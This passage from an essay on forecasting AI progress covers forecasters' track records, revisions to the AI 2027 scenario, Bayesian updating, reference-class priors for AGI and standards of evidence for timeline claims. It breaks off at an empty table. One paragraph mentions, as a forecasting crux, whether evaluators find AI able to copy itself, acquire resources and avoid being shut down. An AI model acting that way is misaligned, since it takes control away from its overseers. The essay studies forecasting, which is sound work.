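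The same panel's forecasts for an eight-hour horizon also look late. The median superforecaster gave even odds of reaching it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. A horizon of three hours in April 2026 that doubled every seven months would reach eight hours in early 2027. Progress may slow before then, or METR may be unable to measure such a horizon reliably, but the forecasters would have had to expect something like that to justify their later dates.

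Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did better. But superforecasters were slightly more accurate than experts on both time-horizon questions, and the difference between the groups is small compared with the error they share. Skill at forecasting elections or wars apparently did not help much with forecasting a fast exponential trend.

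The scoring has weaknesses. Todd picked the questions and graded himself, and his finding that he was too cautious supports the argument he published in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on risks from AI. But the figures are easy to check, and he includes a forecast that may prove too high, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

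His sample is also small. In his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range three times and above it twice. If the ranges were meant to be right 80% of the time and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. His misses are therefore weak evidence that he was badly calibrated. They matter more because nearly everyone else on the panel missed in the same direction by a wider margin.

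### Were company leaders any better?

Todd scored company leaders' forecasts and says they were only a little too optimistic. He says a good rule was to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

AI Forecast Ledger gives a much worse impression. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions and graded four as misses. One miss was Hinton's. In the other three, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one hit was the prediction that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

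The two accounts use different standards. The Ledger grades a forecast at its deadline, so an event that comes three months late counts as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are presumably bolder than most. Some of its verdicts depend on interpretation, since people can disagree about when agents have "joined the workforce".

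Todd's rule multiplies the promised time by one to three. In the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman said AGI was a "couple of years" away. Under the rule, that would become two to six years, or a date between 2028 and 2032. This is only an illustration, because the rule is based on promises about the next few months and excludes promises whose deadlines haven't passed, including every promise about AGI.

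### How did AI 2027 do?

*AI 2027* is one of the few detailed scenarios that readers can check month by month. Todd, citing its authors, says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. At that pace, an event the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen between April 2028 and early 2029. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It gave the largest AI company an annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

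How accurate the scenario looks depends on the measure. Naam finds that it greatly overestimated AI when judged by the research tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI, though he calls many of the forecasters' predictions stunningly accurate. Most of the scenario's boldest claims concern 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

The authors have revised their dates several times. The table gives two of the authors' median dates for the "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff, and the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

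| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About early 2031 |
| Before METR's November 2026 report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| After it | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both had moved their dates later during 2025, then brought them forward again in the April revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives their reasons. New models had continued the fast trend since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by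 about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. He based that part on his impression of one model rather than on a measurement of what an automated coder needs.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier but changed their method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now consider the time horizon a weak basis for the forecast and prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes engineers *u* times as fast, the forecasters estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double and extend that trend to the level of an automated coder.

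The largest revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

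Sceptics could take so many revisions as a sign that the forecasts are worthless. But a good forecaster should revise, and the revisions should follow a pattern. The chance they give an event today should equal the average of the chances they expect to give later:

P(now) = q × P(after news that raises it) + (1 − q) × P(after other news),

where *q* is the probability of the first kind of news. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by some date and thinks there is a one in four chance of news that would raise it to 60%. Without that news, the estimate should fall to 20%, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Such a forecaster will usually drift towards later dates and occasionally jump to much earlier ones. If they can tell in advance which way they will move, they should have moved already.

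*AI 2027* looks better by this test than the surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier in every round. Slow reaction to the evidence would produce this pattern, although three moves in the same direction could also be chance, and the respondents change between rounds.

It is harder to judge whether the November jump was too large. Lifland moved his median by about three years, mostly because of one heavily redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling for much more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he also thinks that many of them are only now making updates they should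 have made earlier. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this about a 4% chance. If it happened, it should change his mind a good deal, but the fact that he thought it so unlikely is also a reason to check that it happened.

### How much should a forecaster's interests count?

Company leaders who need investors benefit from saying that AGI is near. The financial writer Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, suspects this kind of bias in a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's effects on the economy. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year, which Klement attributes partly to "talking your own book".

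He may be right, but insiders also know things that others don't, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Their record since 2025 helps a little, because Todd found that company leaders predicted what AI systems would be able to do more accurately than superforecasters did. Anyone who had ignored the leaders because of their interests would have made worse forecasts. Their claims about economic growth have no comparable record, and running an AI laboratory is less of an advantage in predicting growth.

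How much a statement counts as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI within three years 90% of the time if the company's private results pointed that way, and 75% of the time if they didn't, because investors like to hear it. The prediction is only 1.2 times as likely when the results support it, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. For a researcher with nothing to sell, the figures might be 60% and 10%, which would make the same prediction six times as likely when the results support it.

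A strong interest can therefore make a statement almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Motives matter less when others can check the claim. Once outsiders reproduce a company's benchmark score, the company's motives no longer matter much. They matter most for claims about unreleased models and about the future.

People outside the companies have interests too. Researchers who think AI will change little are less likely to spend their careers on it, and organisations that work on AI risk attract more attention and money when the danger looks close. They also form a small community. Mother Jones notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has given some of the most alarming recent warnings. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. In 2025, however, *AI 2027* revised its forecast to later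 dates. The revision weakened the message of its own title, which is a reason to take it seriously.

Prominent critics have reputations to defend. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus reprints his reasons from the summer of 2025 for rejecting timelines of two to three years. He argued, among other things, that language models couldn't reliably follow the rules of chess, had no stable model of the world and showed no sign of outcompeting human scientists outside menial work. Some of this may have been accurate in 2025. But according to Todd, when the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 the kind of mathematical progress that followed, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". His broader claim, that it was absurd to expect solutions to all of these problems within 24 to 36 months, can't be settled before the summer of 2027.

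### From benchmark questions to AGI

The recent record should move some late forecasts of AGI more than others, depending on the forecaster's reasons. If a panellist chose 2050 because they expected benchmark scores to rise slowly, they should now choose an earlier year. If they expected scores to rise fast but carry over poorly to real work, the missed forecasts on FrontierMath give them little reason to change their date. Panellists don't have to give their reasons as numbers, so the results can't show how many held each view.

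Their answers about the far future also depend heavily on wording. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's experts gave on average a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. AGI is a more demanding target in some respects, and the 23% is a mean, which can exceed the median, but the two answers are still hard to reconcile. A commenter on the announcement also argues that it misreported the 23% result.

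The scored questions are not independent tests either. When a new model is better at mathematics, it is often better at programming too, and it attracts more customers. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would miss on all three questions, so five misses may come from a single mistake. The correct forecasts about GDP and employment don't help choose between the two sides, because Todd, who thinks AGI may come by 2030, and most of the other forecasters expected no large effect yet.

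Whether AGI arrives by a given date will show very little about who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 50%, so the result favours the first by only 1.8 to 1. If it does arrive, the result favours the second by 5 to 1. Four more years without AGI would therefore be only modest evidence against a forecaster who now gives even odds by 2030, but much stronger evidence against one who is nearly certain of it.

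## How much should a reader's prior views count?

A reader's prior view of AGI should count in full, but only once. People with different priors can read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether AGI is near. They make a mistake when they use the prior again to decide which evidence to believe.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

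odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031, and a new result is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at 3% has odds of 3/97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by five gives about 0.155, a probability of about 13%. A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1, which become 5, a probability of about 83%.

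Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 47 percentage points to 70. More results of the same strength would eventually bring them together:

| Independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 5 | Reader who starts at 3% | Reader who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 50% |
| One | 13% | 83% |
| Two | 44% | 96% |
| Three | 79% | 99% |

A wider gap between readers' estimates after a new result therefore doesn't prove that anyone is being unreasonable. But the table assumes that results are independent, and when one new model sets records on several tests, those records are not independent. Extreme priors also take far more evidence to shift. A reader who starts at one in 1,000 needs a combined likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds, and no evidence can move a reader who starts at zero.

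Readers may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. One may think a record benchmark score is five times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, while another may think it is only 1.2 times as likely because laboratories train for such tests. They can settle this by studying the benchmark, but that won't help if they differ only in their priors.

### Where can a prior on AGI come from?

One source of prior views is the observation that extraordinary things rarely happen, which is why Williams starts with a low prior for a sudden transformation of the world. The same observation supports a less extreme prior for AI that matches skilled workers, since such a system could exist for years before it transformed anything.

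Forecasters usually put a number on a prior view by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and asking how often the event happened in them. Davidson (2021) made the most thorough attempt to do this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI can do.

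Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). This gives a one-half chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years, which is unreasonably high for such an ambitious project.

He therefore replaced the first-year chance of one half with 1/F, where *F* is a number the forecaster chooses. In his preferred version, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(F + n). The chance of failing in each of the next *m* years is then

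(F + n − 1)/(F + n) × (F + n)/(F + n + 1) × … × (F + n + m − 2)/(F + n + m − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (F + n − 1)/(F + n + m − 1). The chance of success within *m* years is therefore

m / (F + n + m − 1).

About 70 years have passed since 1956. With F = 300, the probability of AGI in the next five years is 5/374, or 1.3%. With F = 100, it is 5/174, or 2.9%. Laplace's rule, which is the case F = 2, gives 6.6%.

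Davidson used four reference classes to choose *F*. The last column applies the formula to his figures, again with 70 years of failure:

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.2%; 1.3%; 4.0% |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 2.9%, or below 1.3% |
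| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 2.5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 2.0% |

Davidson had to make a judgement for each row. For the first, he listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then lowered his cautious estimate because the list left out failures. For the third, he assumed there had been two such transformations in history. The conjectures have the best data, but he considered them the least relevant because solving one is not much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

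The second row is a check on the method. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the work, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or highly accurate ten-year forecasts. If it predicts that several such technologies will arrive each decade, it is too high. Davidson assumed that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies and that the expected number of successes in ten years was below 0.5, so he capped the first-year chance.

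### How the other choices change the answer

Counting the years of failure from a different date also changes the result. Some people might start in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. With F = 100, this later start raises the five-year chance from 2.9% to 3.8%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were beginning to represent rational thought in symbols, lowers it to 1.0%. But a year in the seventeenth century brought much less technical progress than a recent one. Davidson suggests giving early years less weight, which removes most of the effect of a very early start.

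The unit of trial matters more. Instead of a calendar year, a trial can be a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, or a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036, made with data up to 2020, were:

| Unit of trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% |
| Researchers' work | 8% |
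| Computation | 15% |

The estimates rise because these inputs have been growing fast, so many trials fit into a few years. He combined the three units, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% would fall to 4.6%.

Forecasters must also decide how firmly to hold their first estimate. If someone starts with a 1/100 annual chance of AGI, fifty years without AGI lower it to 1/150 in Davidson's preferred version. Someone who was very sure of the 1/100 might lower it only to 1/105, while someone who was very unsure might lower it to 1/600.

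The formula undermines the common sceptical argument that 70 years of failure make success in the next few years very unlikely. With F = 300, 70 years of failure reduce the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The five-year figure is low mainly because the forecaster expected AGI to be very hard before anyone had tried to build it. Past failure greatly lowers the estimate only for forecasters who initially expected early success.

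### Should observed progress outweigh the prior?

Davidson's prior leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do, which is the main objection to relying on it now. He wrote that such a prior isn't useful when other evidence is highly reliable and informative. For example, nobody needs one to predict the number of transistors on a chip, because the number has followed a steady trend. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post explaining the model, denied that a "first trial" at AGI has any sensible probability and called the whole prior useless.

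In 2021 the missing evidence favoured sceptics, at least for the near term. Davidson thought his figures for the next few years were too high because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the person in isolation would be missing different evidence, such as Williams's report that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have verified the proof.

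Evidence of this kind would need a combined likelihood ratio of 74 to bring a reader from 1.3% to even odds, or 34 for a reader who starts at 2.9%. These ratios are less demanding than they sound, because with F = 300 the prior gives even odds that AGI is at least 369 years away, and systems like today's would be surprising if AGI were still centuries off.

Suppose a reader decides that current AI rules out a wait of more than 50 years but reveals nothing else about the date. The new five-year chance is then the old five-year chance divided by the old 50-year chance:

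| First-year chance | Prior chance within 5 years | Prior chance within 50 years | Five-year chance after ruling out longer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3,000 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 12% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 2.9% | 23% | 13% |

The priors in the second column differ by a factor of 18, but the final probabilities are almost the same. For anyone who accepts that AGI is within 50 years, the choice of reference class hardly matters, and the argument is then about trends and bottlenecks. A sceptic who thinks language models are the wrong basis for AGI can still reject that premise, because they would expect impressive results from these models even if AGI were very far away.

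### When a surprising result suggests a mistake

Readers can legitimately use a prior to judge a study, because a very surprising result is some evidence that the study went wrong. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 20% chance of being flawed, in which case it is right half the time. It would then report that a claim is true with 90% probability if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, so a report that the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 9.

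| | Reader who starts at 3% | Reader who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true, after reading the study | 22% | 90% |
| Chance that the study is flawed, after reading it | 81% | 20% |

The first reader suspects the study, and the second trusts it as much as before. Both are right to do so, since they disagree about its quality only because they disagree about the claim.

The first reader would then be wrong to treat the study as weak evidence because it has an 81% chance of being flawed. Recalculating the likelihood ratio on that basis gives about 1.5 instead of 9, which raises the original 3% to only 4.4%. The 81% already includes the reader's prior, so this calculation counts the prior twice and discards most of the evidence. A reader who is nearly certain that AGI is close could make the same mistake with a disappointing result.

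Readers also bias their conclusions when they check unwelcome studies more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose ten equally strong studies split five to five on a question, and careful checking would find a fatal flaw in two on each side. A reader who checks only the unwelcome studies keeps five that support their view and three that oppose it. If each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction, the reader gets a combined ratio of 4 in favour of what they already believed, although the evidence is evenly balanced. Spending more time on surprising results can be sensible, but readers who do so should allow for the flaws they would have found by checking the other studies as carefully.

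### What experiments show about biased readers

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment on prior views. The researchers gave 48 undergraduates, who either supported or opposed capital punishment, two purported studies each on whether it deters crime. One study seemed to confirm the student's view and the other seemed to contradict it. The researchers also swapped the studies' methods between students, so the same method supported deterrence for some and undermined it for others.

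Lord and colleagues found that students on both sides rated the study that supported their view as more convincing. Students also reported holding their original views more strongly after reading the same mixed evidence, which left the two sides further apart. This tendency to accept welcome evidence easily and scrutinise the rest is called biased assimilation.

The difference in ratings could be reasonable, as the 81% in the example above was. The polarisation is harder to defend, because if two studies are equally strong and point in opposite directions, their likelihood ratios cancel, and readers should end up about where they started.

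The polarisation is also less well established than the bias in ratings. The evidence for it in the original experiment was students' own reports of how their beliefs had changed, which are a poor substitute for measuring beliefs before and after. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no sign that unwelcome information made people hold their original view more strongly. So readers of AI forecasts probably judge unwelcome studies too harshly, but there is little reason to think showing them those studies will backfire.

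### What happened when the two sides talked for eight weeks

If people disagreed about AI mainly because they didn't know the other side's arguments, long discussion should reduce the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Estimates of that chance depend partly on forecasts of AGI.

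Eleven participants were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The other eleven were experts who were worried about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. Their median estimates hardly converged:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
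| Worried | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which get much of the attention in public debate, were weaker cruxes.

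A good crux was still useful to an individual. For at least half of each group, the researchers found a question about as informative as the one in this example. A sceptic whose estimate is 1% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. The event would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which is respectable evidence but would leave the sceptic's estimate far below the other group's.

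The groups agreed about much of the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups put similar chances on AI doing severe harm within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

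Much of the gap came from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Neither side could refute the other's starting point with a forecast that resolves by 2030.

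This study was small, and the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so it may understate how far ordinary readers would converge. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the worried participants. Scholars in other fields report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those researchers could test their disagreement by running a study together, but nobody can test forecasts for the year 2100 that way.

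For each camp, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers can be sensible, because they may have learned something new. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group can keep its view long after the evidence has changed.

### Isolated demands for rigour

Proponents of short timelines accuse sceptics of making "isolated demands for rigour", Scott Alexander's phrase for applying a strict standard only to claims one dislikes. A sceptic might reject *AI 2027* because nobody has validated its model, then say without any model that AGI is at least thirty years away. Another might dismiss METR's time horizon because it rests on too few tasks, but cite METR's trial of 16 programmers as proof that AI doesn't help.

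Sceptical readers usually defend a demanding standard by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports this in one sense, because a reader who gives imminent AGI a 3% probability needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 32 to reach even odds, while a reader who starts at 20% needs only 4. But that higher requirement already accounts for the first reader's doubt. If they also refuse to count any result that other groups haven't replicated, they penalise the same claim twice. Weak evidence should instead get a likelihood ratio close to 1, and several weak results can still add up if they are independent. For example, three with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8.

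Too much default scepticism has already led good forecasters to underestimate AI progress. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. That outcome would have supported a forecast of 20% almost nine times as strongly. This was a single question, but it shows that treating every dramatic prediction as equally far-fetched can make forecasts less accurate.

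Some differences in standards are fair, though. "AGI will arrive in 2028" is a much narrower claim than "AGI will not arrive within five years", and it should start with a lower probability for that reason alone.

### Priors that look like findings

Sceptics reply that the proponents' models present their authors' priors as findings. *AI 2027* and Biological Anchors both set influential inputs by judgement. Davidson acknowledges that he did the same, and that he sometimes adjusted his inputs depending on whether the resulting probability of AGI seemed reasonable. To that extent, his 8% estimate reflects his prior views as well as the model's calculations. He also says that other people using his framework would reach different results.

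Readers can test a model by replacing the author's inputs with their own. If the result is roughly what they already believed, the model has helped them organise that belief but added no evidence. The same test applies to sceptical estimates. The figure in "Reference classes give AGI a 1.3% chance in five years" comes mostly from choosing F = 300, not from measurement.

Such a model can still reveal inconsistent beliefs. Someone who would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first century of research must set *F* to about 100, which implies a chance of nearly 3% in the next five years. If they now put that chance at 0.1%, they need to point to evidence that lowered it. The fact that AGI has never been built isn't enough, because the formula already includes 70 years of failure.

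### Writing the prior down first

Both sides can guard against these mistakes by writing down, before they read a study, how likely they think the claim is and how likely each possible result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2031. Before seeing the results of a new trial on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, the reader writes down the first two columns of figures below. The other two columns follow from Bayes' rule.

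| Result of the trial | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least twice as fast | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 22% |
| A smaller speed-up | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 8% |
| No speed-up | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 4% |

The figures are guesses, but the reader made them before knowing which would be convenient. A sceptic who wrote this table can't dismiss a twofold speed-up as irrelevant to AGI, and a proponent can't dismiss a null result because the tools were a few months old. If the trial turns out to have a serious flaw, the reader can still change the ratios, but should first ask whether the same flaw would have mattered if the result had gone the other way. The table also shows whether a reader would raise their probability whatever the trial found, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

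Two readers can give the same probability on very different amounts of evidence. One may put the chance of imminent AGI at 3% after years of studying AI, and another may do so because the idea sounds strange. The second should expect to change that estimate much more after reading good evidence. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and against it.

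Nobody can now write down an uninformed prior, because everyone has already seen a lot of AI progress. Readers can instead start from their current probability, as long as they then update only on new evidence.

McDiarmid (2021) recorded 1,096 psychologists' beliefs about published findings before large projects tried to replicate them, and again once the results were in. The psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had predicted, but less than Bayes' rule required if they trusted the replications. The study had no comparison group that skipped the first step, so it can't show that writing predictions down made people more open-minded. But the written predictions made it possible to measure how far their updating fell short.

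## What standard of evidence should a timeline claim meet?

A timeline claim deserves trust to the extent that others could find out if it was wrong. No AGI forecast fully meets that standard yet, whether it predicts an early or late date. Weak forecasts can still guide decisions, but mainly when the same choice is best across a wide range of probabilities.

### What RAND's ratings measure

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence that often come up in discussions of timelines:

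| Evidence | Robustness | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | The resources available for training |
| Capital investment | High | The industry's belief in near-term progress |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | The direction of surveys, markets and models |
| Scaling laws (regular gains from more computing power and data) | Medium | Whether those gains continue |
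| Specific dates | Low | Point estimates from various methods |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Projected effects on output and jobs |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. The high rating for investment therefore means only that companies clearly believe in near-term progress. That belief could be wrong, and Sarma and colleagues note that companies may also spend heavily because they fear falling behind a rival.

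The high rating for the movement of forecasts is harder to defend. It treats surveys, prediction markets and models as independent methods, yet the same report warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Forecasts have moved, but that movement isn't additional evidence for a reader who has already counted the benchmark scores and time horizons behind it.

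Sarma and colleagues give no formula for the ratings, so another team might reach different ones. They disclose that three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted most of the prose. The researchers had to correct invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims, and each of them checked every reference. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one side, but allowed that the models might share blind spots. All three models come from companies whose progress the report assesses. This doesn't show bias, but it fits awkwardly with the report's recommendation that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

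That recommendation is part of a larger programme of stress-testing. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to rebuild influential models such as Biological Anchors and vary their main inputs. Other teams would build competing models with different structures, and "red teams" would look for conditions in which a forecast fails. They also want regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to show which forecasters deserve more weight.

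Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

### Evidence-based policy and climate models

Some critics of short timelines want the kind of evidence governments look for when making evidence-based policy. By this standard, a finding should survive scrutiny and replication before anyone acts on it, and intuitions, stories and models that lack wide scientific acceptance are not enough.

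Requiring evidence from controlled trials works well for a drug or a teaching method, because researchers can try the drug or method on some people but not others and then repeat the trial. Nobody can run a trial of the year in which AGI arrives. If critics apply the standard consistently, they must reject every predicted date, both "by 2028" and "not before 2040". The standard is more useful for judging precautions. Researchers can test whether a safety evaluation detects a dangerous ability, for instance, without knowing when AGI will arrive.

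Climate modelling is a closer comparison, and Sarma and colleagues name it as a field whose level of scrutiny AI forecasters should match. Climate scientists can't observe the climate of 2100 either, but they can run their models over past decades and compare the output with measured temperatures, and separate groups can run competing models on the same emissions assumptions. Their warming projections are also conditional on a given path of emissions, so a wrong guess about emissions doesn't refute the physics.

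AI forecasters could separate their assumptions in the same way. Cotra underestimated how fast computing power would grow and algorithms would improve, but that error alone doesn't show whether she was right about how much computation transformative AI needs. If forecasters reported a model's results for several growth rates, readers could judge the two assumptions separately.

The comparison with climate science has a limit, because climate models rest on well-tested physics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of AI risk forecasts, use asteroid impacts as a simpler example of what a good theory allows in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one happens because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model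 how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. AI progress depends on inventions and government decisions, and no comparable theory connects today's systems with AGI. Forecasters can adopt the practices of climate science, but they shouldn't expect its precision yet.

### Six requirements

These standards, and the failures of past forecasts, suggest six requirements for a timeline claim:

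1. It should name a target and a date that a judge could settle. Otherwise its author can redefine AGI after the event.
2. Its data and code should be open. Titotal found a nine-month error in the *AI 2027* model because he could read the code. If a company can't publish its data, it can at least let an outside group inspect them, as Anthropic did with METR.
3. It should state its uncertainty, including the chance that the whole method is wrong. A model can't calculate that chance for itself, so the forecaster should show it as a separate judgement.
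4. It should predict data that its author did not use to build it. A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still say little about next year.
5. Independent people should have reproduced it. Rerunning the same code can expose a bug, but only a model built on different assumptions can show how much the original assumptions mattered.
6. Its author should say in advance what would count against it, preferably something that could happen well before the date. Without this, a forecaster can explain away every disappointing result.

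A claim that meets all six requirements can still be wrong, and someone with good private information may make a claim that meets none of them. Readers can use the requirements to judge how far to rely on a claim without trusting the person who made it.

### Three claims, including a sceptical one

According to Sarma and colleagues, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2026 that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years, so by January 2028. Cotra's Biological Anchors, published in 2020, had a median of about 2050. In the third claim, an invented example of a kind common online, a sceptic in October 2025 gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2032.

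| Requirement | Amodei | Cotra | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
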